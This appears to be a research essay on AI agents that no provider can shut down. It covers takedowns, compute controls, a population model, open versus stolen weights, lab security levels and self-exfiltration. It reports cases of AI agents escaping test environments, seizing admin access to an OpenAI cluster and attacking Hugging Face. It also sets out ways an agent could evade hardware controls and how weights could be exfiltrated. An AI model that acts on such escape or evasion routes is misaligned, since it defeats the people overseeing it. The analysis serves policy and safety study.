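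Broader studies suggest that recovery is common. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) cites research that found most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, though the effect lasted longer when police seized something. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) studied a global operation against websites that sell attacks that flood other sites with traffic. Attacks fell from about 55 million a week to 45 million, then recovered over a few weeks. The two largest sellers had survived, and new small ones replaced some of those police had closed.

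### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference between a botnet and an AI agent is the hardware they need. The Kimwolf botnet spread to more than 2 million devices, mostly cheap Android TV boxes, because a bot needs hardly any memory. When Zhou and Freeman split a model across 15 such boxes, it took many minutes to produce a single reply. A capable agent needs at least a good graphics card, so it can run undetected on far fewer machines, and a machine's owner is more likely to notice a busy GPU than a slightly slower television.

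Some copies can use a model running on another machine, which also helps defenders. Most of the copies in Guan and colleagues' network had no suitable GPU of their own. If all the copies in a network like that relied on a few machines with GPUs, switching those machines off would stop the other copies unless they found another model.

In other ways, an agent would be harder to stop than a bot. A bot that is cut off from its operator usually can't start new attacks because it waits for orders, but an agent with a local model can choose its next step itself. CrowdStrike also benefited because Sality's operator couldn't fix the weakness in machines that were already infected. An agent that can write code might respond to an attack by changing how it communicates, although nobody has tested this in a real takedown.

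The owners of machines in a botnet also tend to support a takedown, at least once they find out about the infection. An operator who set up an agent deliberately may want to keep it, and can download the same weights again after a seizure. A forgotten agent is much easier to stop, because nobody will rebuild it the way Trickbot's operators rebuilt Emotet. Unless it can copy itself, switching off its machine once is enough.

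### Can anyone police the hardware?

If agents need expensive machines, governments might be able to stop them by controlling who can buy or rent those machines. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) argued that people were paying too little attention to agents that copy themselves and adapt to survive, and called for a nonproliferation treaty. The post led to a dispute about how hard it would be to prevent such agents from getting computing power.

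Those who thought such agents could be stopped accepted that an agent might make money through crime, which is difficult to prevent. But they expected it to have much more trouble spending the money on powerful machines, because sellers and cloud companies could check their customers. An agent would also become easier to notice as its operation grew. And if governments could agree to slow AI development, they could presumably also agree to restrict rogue agents' computing power.

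Their opponents replied that too many powerful machines were already in circulation. An agent could recruit people to buy gaming cards in shops, take deliveries through intermediaries, or set up a fake AI startup. Some countries would have looser rules than others. The agent could divide itself into dozens or hundreds of cells with separate security and put its machines in ordinary office buildings, where each group would use too little power to attract attention. One participant had just rented three servers, each with eight H100s, without an identity check.

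Small rentals can also be combined to run a large model. One estimate is for a model of about 10 terabytes, several times the size of Kimi K3, split across 20 servers with eight GPUs each. Each server passes only about 32 kilobytes per token to the next, so an ordinary data-centre connection of 1 gigabyte per second could carry around 30,000 tokens per second. At half that rate, the GPUs would run at roughly a fifth to a quarter of capacity. By this estimate, the setup is borderline but probably workable.

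The two sides disagreed less than it first appears. The sceptics conceded that governments could probably keep rogue agents away from most of the world's GPUs and that such agents would struggle to compete with large companies. They argued only that it would be hard to shut down every rogue agent.

Hardware controls would probably work for large models but not for small ones. Kimi K3 needs about sixteen H200s, which would cost more than $34,000 a month to rent even at the H100 price assumed earlier. Relatively few companies rent out such machines, and they could check their customers' identities. A 27-billion-parameter model fits on a gaming card that many people already have at home, and checks on future sales won't cover those cards.

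Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, proposes starting with new chips, which could have tamper-resistant hardware that reports their location and stops them from working if it is disabled. Governments could also limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent from large data centres. A fairly small number of these centres already hold most AI computing power, which makes tracking easier. But Barnett warns that the number of untracked chips matters as well as their share, because a small fraction of a very large total could still be enough.

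### When every copy has to stop

A company that wants to end a nuisance has to find one agent. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours halting the development of more advanced AI, considers a case in which a government needs to stop every copy of a catastrophically dangerous model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but running it takes only a few, so after the developer publishes the weights, the government would have to monitor even small groups of chips.

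Deleting the model wouldn't guarantee that every copy was gone. The weights of the largest open models are about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and training leaves copies on many machines. If only a small group had received the weights, the authorities might be able to stop them from spreading, but they still couldn't prove to another government that no copy remained. Barnett therefore thinks releasing such a model is almost impossible to reverse, and expects an agent that could also acquire machines and copy itself to be extraordinarily difficult to shut down.

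This argument is persuasive about proof, but it concerns a much more dangerous model than the one the mailbox agent runs on. Barnett's plan would let people keep using existing AI systems because it treats them as not catastrophically dangerous. He also accepts that some agents might spread widely without being able to cause large-scale harm. For those agents, removing most copies could be enough, even if the takedown had to be repeated.

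*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines three options the United States could use if ordinary measures had failed. Each might have a global effect at short notice. The study assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent threat of catastrophe.

The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The machines might still survive, because a metal-sided building without windows weakens the pulse by a factor of ten. A data centre could therefore keep its computers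 while the surrounding region lost its power grid. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would avoid the explosions, but it would disrupt banking, public safety and industry. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- Stop the largest networks from announcing routes for traffic. The US government would need control of nearly all of these networks at once, and many are based abroad.
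- Shut down the root servers, which sit at the top of the system that turns domain names into numerical addresses. Nine of their 12 operators are American. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
- Disconnect the places where networks and undersea cables meet. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but the rest could find other routes.

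None of these would delete the AI. Copies with local models would keep running, and people would have to coordinate the search for them without the internet.

The remaining option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power it needs, and others would search for its copies and delete them. Defenders could run these programs on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have only the computing power it could steal. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other options, but nobody has built such a tool, and it could itself get out of control.

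The study is good evidence that no one has a safe global off switch. It is much weaker evidence on whether local takedowns would fail, because Vermeer deliberately leaves out measures such as cutting power to a data centre. He expects these to be better than global measures whenever the authorities can identify specific targets, and recommends that countries plan together before a crisis so that they can act locally and quickly.

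Anyone trying to stop such an agent would first have to identify it as the source of an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution was one of the main things the participants needed before they could choose a response. Even OpenAI, which held the records, needed eight days to connect the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

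## How downloadable weights change the origins of ownerless agents

A takedown does much less good if someone can start the same kind of agent again the next day. How easily they can do this depends on where the agents came from.

In the older view, a model escapes during a laboratory test or someone steals its weights from the laboratory, and every ownerless agent descends from that one copy. If the laboratory prevents the escape or theft, there are no ownerless agents to remove.

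OpenAI's agents came close to becoming ownerless in July 2026, when they attacked Hugging Face. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers called the attack the first real-world case of AI escaping human control. But Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, an essay on AI policy, notes that the agents didn't copy their weights or look for other machines to run on.

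When a model's weights are public, an ownerless agent can originate without the model escaping or being stolen from its developer. Anyone who has the file can start an agent today, another next month and a replacement after a takedown. These agents can become ownerless when their operators deliberately release them, neglect them or lose control of them. The model copy from which a population of agents starts is called its seed, and any stored copy of the weights can serve as one. Stolen weights can lead to the same situation if the thief posts them online.

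### A model of launches, copies and removals

A small model makes the difference between the two pictures exact. Let N be the number of ownerless agents running. Each month, a new ones appear, either because someone launches them that way or because an existing agent loses its owner. Each running agent makes r copies a month on average. Agents disappear at a rate of m per agent per month, whether someone switches them off, their machines break or their money runs out. The monthly change in N is then:

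a + rN − mN

Suppose that a is 20, r is 0.1 and m is 0.5. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. With 10 agents running, 20 more appear, the existing ones make 1 copy and 5 disappear, so the population grows by 16. With 50 running, the 20 launches and 5 copies exactly replace the 25 that disappear. If m exceeds r, the population settles at a/(m − r), which here is 20/0.4 = 50.

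| Situation | a | r | m | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 agents escape once, with no launches afterwards | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Falls below 1 after about ten months |
| Launches continue | 20 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Settles at 50 |
| Launches continue and removal is twice as fast | 20 | 0.1 | 1.0 | Settles at about 22 |
| Launches continue and agents copy themselves more often | 20 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Settles at 200 |
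| Copying is faster than removal | 20 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Grows without limit |

In reality, a shortage of suitable machines would eventually stop the growth in the last row.

Other models of agent populations focus on copying. *Self-Sovereign Agent* predicts that a line of agents will persist when it creates new instances faster than others can take them down (r > m). Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, use a similar condition for agents that break into computers to run more agents. Neither condition includes a steady supply of launches from outside the population. With that supply, a population can last indefinitely even if its members copy themselves too slowly to replace their losses, or not at all.

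*Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) proves a related result using a model from ecology, in which one population keeps supplying members to another that would die out alone. In its example, coding agents have permission to copy themselves for large tasks, and a small fraction of the copies start copying themselves outside the permitted environment. Monitoring removes these unauthorised agents fast enough that each leaves fewer than one successor on average, so every unauthorised line eventually dies out. But the expected number of unauthorised agents can still grow without limit if the authorised population keeps expanding and producing more of them.

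Repeated launches also matter when copying is faster than removal, because a single agent may disappear before it makes its first copy. If a laboratory lost control of one agent, and copying and removal happened at random with r at 0.6 and m at 0.5, the agent's line would have a five in six chance of dying out. If people launched 20 such agents in a month, there would be about a 97% chance that at least one line survived. Cadotte compares this to a virus that spreads poorly among people but keeps reaching them from animals, which gives it many opportunities to adapt.

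### What revocation and takedowns can achieve

Suppose all 50 agents in the example call one hosted model and have no substitute. If the provider withdraws the model, all 50 stop and nobody can launch another agent that uses it, so both a and N fall to zero.

If the 50 agents run on downloaded weights, all of them keep running after the model is withdrawn. Removing the download page may reduce the launch rate a, but for a popular model a probably never falls to zero. Even if all 50 agents were taken down, 20 launches a month would bring the number back to 25 within two months and 45 within six.

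Downloadable weights also make it harder to find who is responsible. After an escape from a laboratory, investigators can look for one organisation, which has records and a strong reason to help. Twenty launches a month, however, might come from 20 people who have never heard of one another. Stopping one of them would reduce the settled population only from 50 to 47.5. If one person were behind 15 of the launches, stopping them would reduce it to 12.5. Tracing operators is therefore still worthwhile, especially if a few of them launch most of the agents.

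Payments may help investigators trace an agent's copies to a person. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes designs in which all the copies share a wallet with their developer or pay part of their earnings into one. If each copy keeps its own wallet and all its earnings, investigators have no such payments to follow. Hu and Rong (2026) write in *Sovereign Agents* that responsibility for agents on blockchain infrastructure is spread among designers, infrastructure companies and the people who govern or invest in the network, so even a complete list of participants might not identify who should answer for the agent.

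The number of forgotten agents will probably rise as more people run their own. If a million people ran agents and one in 50,000 abandoned one each month, that alone would produce the 20 new ownerless agents in the example. Twice as many users would produce 40. Hu and Fangting compare this to feral animals and argue that every domesticated species has produced a wild population because some animals always escape. This can happen without any particular farm making a serious mistake.

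### Old models as seeds

Once a provider retires a hosted model, people usually can't start new agents from it, but they can start agents from a downloaded model for as long as somebody has the file and a machine that can run it. The second firm could put its Llama model on a backup drive and start a new agent from it five years later.

Weights can also become more useful after their release. Meta published its 405-billion-parameter Llama model in July 2024, before open-weight developers commonly trained models to reason at length. By February 2025, researchers had published 1,000 worked examples that people could use to add this ability to an existing model with little computation. Better harnesses can help as well. A developer who tests a model before publishing it therefore can't be sure what people will be able to do with the same weights two years later.

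An old model may struggle to break into machines whose owners have fixed the weaknesses it knows about, and it will have to compete with newer and cheaper models for paid work. Old seeds can therefore keep *a* above zero even as the agents they produce become easier to remove.

### When one large escape matters more

Laboratory accidents still matter when weights are public. Crawley and Tanaka show that a large escape could be much more dangerous than the same number of agents launched separately, because agents that work together may be better at breaking into computers. In their model, r rises with the size of the population, so a small group shrinks but a group above some critical size grows, even though no individual agent has become more capable.

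For example, suppose that r jumps from 0.1 to 0.6 once 100 agents are working together. With 20 launches a month, the population would settle at 50 and never reach 100. With 60 launches a month, it would rise towards 150, pass 100 on the way and keep growing. An escape of 120 agents would pass the threshold immediately.

Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and don't claim to predict real populations. The theory assumes that the agents cooperate. OpenAI's agents cooperated in July, but they were all running in the same company's systems. Agents launched by strangers in different countries might never find one another, or might have conflicting instructions. Sixty scattered launches a month would then be much less dangerous than the calculation implies.

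### Documented cases

The best-documented population of largely unsupervised agents is Spore.fun, which a team at the Phala Network launched in December 2024. Hu and Rong studied its agents' posts and transactions and interviewed the developers for *Spore in the Wild* (2025). Each agent promotes its own cryptocurrency token on X to pay for its computing. If the token's total value reaches $500,000 within a set time, such as 14 days, the agent's software creates offspring with slightly different settings; otherwise, the agent has to shut itself down.

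The original agent had two children, and the next three generations had six, four and one members. By 18 May 2025, only the original was still running. Automated traders seriously threatened the young agents by buying up new tokens the moment they appeared, before ordinary buyers could. The developers had to change the launch procedure twice to protect later generations. Within five months, agents were being lost faster than they were copying themselves, and nobody kept launching new founders to replace them.

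These agents were probably never ownerless. *Sovereign Agents* states that not even the person who deploys a Spore.fun agent can shut it down alone. But the earlier case study by the same two authors reports that the developers had a kill switch and could terminate any agent at will. The case study is more convincing on this point because it draws on interviews with those developers. It is also unclear whether the agents' shared language model had public weights.

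*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer example of an open-weight agent, from an experiment with six persistent agents that had no assigned task. One of them, nyx, used a local copy of Google's Gemma 4 26B, and the other five used hosted models. The researchers built the agents on OpenClaw but removed its instruction not to pursue self-preservation, replication or resources. The agents then acted on their own initiative much more often, although the researchers made other changes around the same time.

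By mid-June 2026, the experiment had been running for about twelve weeks. No model provider could have shut off nyx, but the researchers could. They also created the agents' accounts, repaired faults and paid the bills. Air and colleagues likewise controlled the machines that held their agents' copies.

There is no well-documented population of ownerless agents running on downloaded weights. The evidence that people intend to create one is also thin. Hyperdimensional reports first-hand encounters with people, some of them well funded, who said they planned to release swarms of self-supporting agents, but it doesn't identify anyone who has done it.

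This doesn't show that ownerless agents are absent, because from outside, a forgotten mailbox agent looks the same as one whose owner is happy with it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* acknowledged in April 2026 that no fully self-sovereign agents existed, but its definition requires an agent to fund itself, spread to new machines and adapt, none of which a forgotten agent needs to do. Many people have installed OpenClaw, and people often neglect their Ollama servers, so at least a few forgotten agents probably exist already.

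### Can self-hosted agents pay their way?

Permanent access to weights may matter little if agents that run on them can't pay for their machines. OpenLife supports this objection. Its agents started with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep going before the money ran out. The researchers then kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. The first income any of them earned was $5, enough to cover eight hours of the allowance, from a stranger who bought a book of essays by an agent that used Claude.

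Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents and their surroundings. The agents were much worse at finding profitable work than at solving problems that people gave them. Many websites also blocked them with phone verification and tests designed to exclude software.

Other evidence is mixed. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a 2025 benchmark on which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects, but agents have improved considerably since then. It also cites a developer's report that an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. If the report is accurate and the income continued, it would cover a machine at $1 an hour and leave about $32 a week for other expenses.

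In the model, running out of money increases m but doesn't reduce a to zero. At the $360 a month assumed earlier for a rented graphics card, $600 lasts 50 days. If 20 people a month each launched an agent with $600, and the agents stopped only when the money ran out, about 33 would be running at any time even if none earned anything. A forgotten agent that costs an office $13 a month could last much longer.

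The objection is much stronger as an argument against rapid growth. An agent that can't pay for one machine can't rent a second for its copy, so r will stay close to zero unless the agent finds free computing power. It could steal some, as criminals already do when they use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Hyperdimensional predicts that competition will push down the pay for ordinary online work and that many agents will turn to crime. But stealing computing power gives the machine's owner a reason to remove the agent, so theft could increase m as well as r.

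*Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that an agent needs only one profitable niche, or occasional periods of profit, and that falling computing costs will make this easier. Spore.fun's original agent found such a niche. It had $114,072 in its wallet in May 2025, enough to rent the same graphics card for about 26 years if it could spend the full amount. But its income depended on people speculating on its token, and none of its 13 descendants survived in the same business.

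## Open releases or stolen frontier weights as the likelier source

An agent that no provider can shut off needs a copy of the model's weights outside the developer's control. Someone might download that copy, as the second firm did with Llama, or steal it from a company that keeps its weights private. A download is more likely today because far more people have downloaded weights than stolen ones. Stolen weights may be more dangerous, since the best private models can do more than any that can be downloaded.

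### The comparison in factors

The harm from either source depends on how many people hold the weights, how likely each is to let an agent loose, how long that agent lasts, and how much harm it does while it runs. The number of new agents a month, *a* in the earlier model, is the number of holders multiplied by each holder's monthly chance of letting an agent loose.

Nobody has measured these factors for either source, so the table uses made-up numbers. It leaves out copying and sets the monthly harm from one agent running on published weights to 1.

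| Source | Holders | Monthly chance per holder | New agents a month | Months each lasts | Agents running | Monthly harm per agent | Total monthly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 20 | 2 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Stolen weights, kept secret | 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.3 | 100 | 30 |
| Stolen weights, leaked to the public | 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 100 | 1,200 |

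Agents running on frontier weights last longer in this example because they should be better at repairing faults and avoiding removal. Fewer people hold leaked weights than published ones because few could run such a large model.

Published weights produce 400 times as many new agents as a secret theft, but only a third more harm. A public leak would do by far the most harm, but only if one happens. If there were a 1 in 30 chance that one had happened, the expected harm would be 40, the same as from published weights.

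That result depends heavily on the assumption that an agent on frontier weights does 100 times as much harm. If it did only three times as much, a leak would cause less harm than published weights even if the leak were certain. People who disagree about which source matters more may therefore be disagreeing about how much more damage an agent can do with a few months' lead in ability.

### Why published weights are the likelier source

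Anyone can get published weights without breaking into a company or finding a criminal seller. Download counts for GLM-5.3 suggest that tens of thousands of people and organisations may have copies of a single popular model, even allowing for repeat downloads.

Software for running open-weight models is also ready to use, whereas a thief might have to adapt it to a stolen model. According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a thief would still need computing power and the model's architecture, though the thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

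Police have no reason to pursue someone merely for possessing openly released weights. The operator of a Llama agent can rent a machine under their own name and ask for help on a forum when something breaks. Someone with a stolen copy of Claude would have to hide it from Anthropic, the police and possibly the compute host, and no reputable inference company would knowingly serve it.

Because so many people have the weights, someone will probably try almost anything the weights make possible. In April 2023, an anonymous developer built ChaosGPT, an early agent instructed to destroy humanity. It did no serious damage. Someone with the same idea today could use a much better model and keep the agent running at home.

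But most users of open-weight models have only enough computing power to run the smaller, weaker ones, which limits the harm each agent can do. A state that steals a frontier model probably has a data centre to run it in.

### What stolen weights would add

Stolen frontier weights are attractive because they are more capable than open-weight models, but their lead is now only a few months. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 unsettled Silicon Valley in July by approaching the performance of the best American models.

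A thief could get a longer lead by taking a model that its developer hasn't released. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough. It also limited its staff's use of one model while it continued testing. During such a pause, nobody outside the developer can buy or download the model, and a thief would have it without the safeguards the developer was waiting for.

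Someone who stole the weights of a model Anthropic has released would also avoid many of its safeguards, because Anthropic's classifiers work only on its own service. The stolen model would still refuse some requests, but the thief could train it not to.

The theft of an unreleased model would also put defenders at a disadvantage, because most security teams would have nothing as good for a while. If the stolen model is already on sale, they can use the same model to find and fix weaknesses.

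The lead could matter a great deal if it covers a dangerous new ability. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Give Safety Measures* (2026), Amodei warned in September that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. If that is right, a thief could have such a model months before anyone could download one. But if open-weight developers kept their present pace, the theft would only bring the danger forward by those months.

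### What a thief would want

A stolen model is a likely source of ownerless agents only if the thief lets it spread or loses control of it. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* briefly surveys thieves' motives, most of which favour secrecy.

Selling public access to the stolen model would be a poor business. The thief would need many chips to match the developer's prices, and the developer could respond by releasing a better model. Selling the weights to another government might bring in more than $100 million, but Banerjee doubts they would be worth that much when open-weight models are only a few months behind.

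A state that wants to build its own models would learn little from the weights beyond the architecture, so it would probably look for the developer's methods too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that these are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that someone can pass on some of them in a short conversation. A state that obtained them could train a similar model without a copy of the original.

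A state's best reason to steal weights is probably to get an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. Banerjee imagines a model that makes a company's researchers five times as productive, and a lagging country could use it to catch up. A state might also want to remove a model's safeguards and use it for surveillance or weapons development.

None of these plans benefits from publishing the weights. Publication would give the state's rivals the same advantage and cause a diplomatic dispute. It could also lead the developer to tighten its security before the state could steal the next model. Even running a public service on the stolen weights might reveal the theft, because a developer could train a model to respond distinctively to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any service it suspected.

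A state would therefore probably run the model on guarded machines. It could do great harm with the model, but an operator could switch the agents off. Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* similarly argues that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its military and security services.

Secrecy can fail, however. An employee might take a copy of the weights, a contractor might leave one on a poorly protected server, or another state might steal the weights again. Each sale would add people who could take or expose a copy.

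An activist could also steal the weights and post them publicly, believing that everyone should have access to AI. Banerjee thinks it very unlikely that activists could break into a leading laboratory, unless AI makes attacks much easier than defence. An employee with the same beliefs could take the weights without breaking in.

### If stolen weights leak

Once stolen weights are public, the developer has the same trouble recalling them as Meta had with LLaMA. The first few days could matter because, as Barnett argues, containment is more likely while only a small group has the files.

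Hugging Face and the large inference companies would probably refuse to host a leaked model, and the developer and the police would have good reason to look for people who did. This would deter most businesses and many hobbyists, so fewer people would have the model than after an authorised release. Those people would be more willing to break the law, and each might be more likely to use the model for something harmful.

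The extra danger from a leaked model would also decline as open-weight developers caught up, because operators could then get similar ability without the legal risk. The leaked model would remain available permanently, but it would be one more old model that operators could start from.

### How well laboratories protect their weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights. Attackers have already used nearly all of them against targets of some kind. The methods range from breaking in through outdated software to bribing employees. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

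The study then sets out five security levels, according to the attackers that a system could probably keep out:

| Level | Attackers it should keep out |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by the world's leading state hacking groups |
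| SL5 | Those groups' top-priority operations |

At SL2, a company keeps its weights on servers rather than laptops but has little protection against its own staff. At SL3, fewer people can reach the weights, and those who can use software that lets them run the model without copying it. At SL4, the company isolates the storage and uses hardware to limit how quickly data can leave.

The speed limit helps because the files are large. At 1 megabyte per second, a thief would need about 12 days to remove a terabyte of weights, which gives the company time to notice. A thief who first quantised the weights from 16 bits to 4 would need only about three days, so the limit has to be strict enough to delay a compressed copy too.

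RAND rates how likely a single operation is to succeed, but a state can try many times, which makes good security harder to achieve. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeded.

Companies say little publicly about which of these levels they meet. Google DeepMind has said it implemented SL2, but the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, had to rely on an estimate for laboratories in general. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside assessment from 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which would protect them against criminals and insiders but not against a determined state.

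The companies have planned for more security than they have achieved. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an earlier review of their policies, found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights against states. Google DeepMind's plans went up to security level 4 (SL4). The review predicted that every company would fall short by the time AI was greatly speeding up AI research.

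In late 2026, Anthropic decided to delay training its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company would use the time partly to "improve the security guarding its model weights". Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees to security, alignment and related work.

Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The decision still suggests that Anthropic considered its existing security inadequate for the model it was about to train. It doesn't show which security level the company had reached or would reach by January.

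### The record of theft

RAND counted one leading model, "and arguably two", that had irreversibly leaked before mid-2024. The clear case was LLaMA, and the arguable one was a Mistral model in January 2024. Meta had already given LLaMA to outside researchers, so its leak is weak evidence of how easily someone could break into a laboratory.

No public report from 2025 or 2026 appears to confirm the theft of a frontier model's weights, though several incidents came close enough to cause confusion. In April 2026, on the day of Mythos Preview's limited release, a group of unauthorised users reached the model through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats this as a serious lapse, but the users did not obtain the weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off.

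Distillation copies a model's abilities without stealing its weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six China-based AI companies of extracting abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. Anthropic believes distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it.

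Distillation nevertheless connects the two sources. If a developer distils a hosted model and publishes the resulting weights, some of the hosted model's ability becomes available for download without any theft. Distillation also gives a would-be thief a cheaper alternative.

The lack of confirmed thefts is good evidence that nobody has recently posted a leading laboratory's private weights, because many people would have noticed, but it is poor evidence about secret theft. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they know about never become public. A state could have stolen a model last year and still be using it secretly.

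### Models that copy out their own weights

A model could also take its own weights, which researchers call self-exfiltration. It would need to reach the files, get them past the company's defences and start a copy on a machine the company didn't control. Palisade's agents copied only open-weight models, so none of them had to get past a laboratory's defences.

A model escaping by itself would be the most direct route to an ownerless agent. It might have no operator from the start, whereas a human thief usually wants to control the model they steal. The escaped model could also have the abilities of an unreleased frontier model.

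Laboratories have already lost control of agents inside their own systems. Johnson reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped test environments in the summer of 2026. In July, agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI cluster using keys that an earlier group had left in a shared store. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI later quarantined the weights of the model involved and put its largest planned training run on hold.

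80,000 Hours doesn't list weight theft among the consequences, but administrator access to a cluster could make it much easier to reach the files stored there. No independent investigator has published an account of this part of the incident, so outsiders can't judge how close the agents came to stealing weights.

Some of the defences against human thieves should also work against models. A strict limit on outgoing data applies whether a person or a model tries to send the file. Defences against disloyal employees may be harder to adapt, because a company that uses agents to write its code has to give them access to many internal systems.

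### Is loss of control mainly a laboratory problem?

Many AI control researchers have worried much less about open-weight models than about models inside laboratories. They expect the most capable models to remain in laboratories, where dangerous behaviour would appear first. The laboratories could then warn everyone else, and governments could act before a developer released the weights of an equally capable model.

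Critics reply that this plan could fail in several ways. A laboratory might keep quiet to protect its business. Researchers disagree about what would count as a serious warning, so an unconvinced developer could publish its model anyway. And because open-weight models are only a few months behind the frontier, governments would have very little time to agree on a response.

The events of 2026 partly support the critics, since outsiders disclosed both the Hugging Face attack and the wiki edits before OpenAI did. But Anthropic searched its own records and reported what it found.

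Defenders of the focus on laboratories have good answers to part of the criticism. Methods for controlling a model help only developers who want to use them, so researchers who work on these methods study careful developers without assuming that everyone will be careful. Defenders also argue that the world is safer if the strongest developers control their models, because those models can help defend against badly controlled ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, likewise expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best defences against carelessly built ones.

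This defence would work better against scattered agents on weak open-weight models than against a leaked copy of the defenders' own best model. It would also depend on defenders having much more computing power, which seems likely as long as large companies own most of the chips.

So far, the known large-scale losses of control have begun with laboratories and their testers. That is partly because people look there, since laboratories run huge numbers of agents and keep records, while nobody investigates a forgotten agent in an office. And OpenAI could have stopped its agents once it knew about them. The most capable agents may first get out of control in laboratories, even if most agents that no provider can stop come from downloaded weights.

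### What would change the comparison

A few well-documented cases of ownerless agents running on downloaded models would make the case that published weights are the likelier source much stronger, and would begin to show how long such agents last. Even high download counts can't provide that evidence.

If open-weight models caught up with the best private ones, a thief would gain almost nothing by stealing private weights. Stolen weights would become more valuable if laboratories kept their best models private for longer, even if the gap between publicly available models stayed the same. Delaying releases for safety could have this effect, which is a good reason to improve weight security during the delays, as Anthropic says it is doing.

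How much evidence of a theft matters would depend on what the thief did with the weights. If investigators found that a state had secretly held a stolen model for two years, secret theft would look more common, but ownerless agents running on stolen weights wouldn't look much more likely. If a current frontier model appeared on BitTorrent, the danger from stolen weights would rise the same day. It would rise further if someone quantised the model to fit on a gaming graphics card, because far more people could then run it.

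Theft would be a less likely source if outside tests showed that the main laboratories had reached SL4 or SL5, so such results could lower its estimate. The estimate for self-exfiltration would rise if a model in a test got past realistic defences and copied its own weights out, especially if nobody had told it to try.

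## Irreversibility in the debate over releasing weights

A developer decides whether and when to publish a model's weights, but it can only make their theft harder, not rule it out. Once the weights are published, nobody can reverse the decision, as Meta, Microsoft and Runway discovered when they tried to remove models. People who study release policy disagree about how much this irreversibility should count when deciding whether to publish.

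### The argument in steps

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. Before release, nobody knows how much harm a model will do, because users find abilities that the tests missed. Hosting the model first gives the developer time to learn about its risks, and the developer can still publish the weights later. The developer should therefore want stronger evidence of safety before publishing the weights than before selling access to the same model.

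A developer can have a reason to delay publishing a model's weights even if publishing would probably do good. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the same point about land in 1974. If building on a wild valley is permanent and its value is uncertain, a planner has a reason to wait even when the expected benefits exceed the costs, because the valley will still be there to build on later.

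Suppose that publishing a model has a 95% chance of producing a benefit of 100 and a 5% chance of a net loss of 1,000. (These numbers are made up.) Publishing now is worth 95 − 50 = 45 on average. If the developer hosts the model for six months first, the benefit falls to 90, but the developer may discover the danger and keep the weights private. Waiting prevents the loss only if the developer discovers the danger, with probability d, and nobody else publishes an equally dangerous model, with probability s. The average value of waiting is then:

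0.95 × 90 − 50 × (1 − d × s) = 35.5 + 50 × d × s

| Choice | d | s | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | | | 45 |
| Wait, sure to discover any danger, no rival release | 1 | 1 | 85.5 |
| Wait, even chance of discovery, no rival release | 0.5 | 1 | 60.5 |
| Wait, even chance of discovery, even chance of a rival release | 0.5 | 0.5 | 48 |
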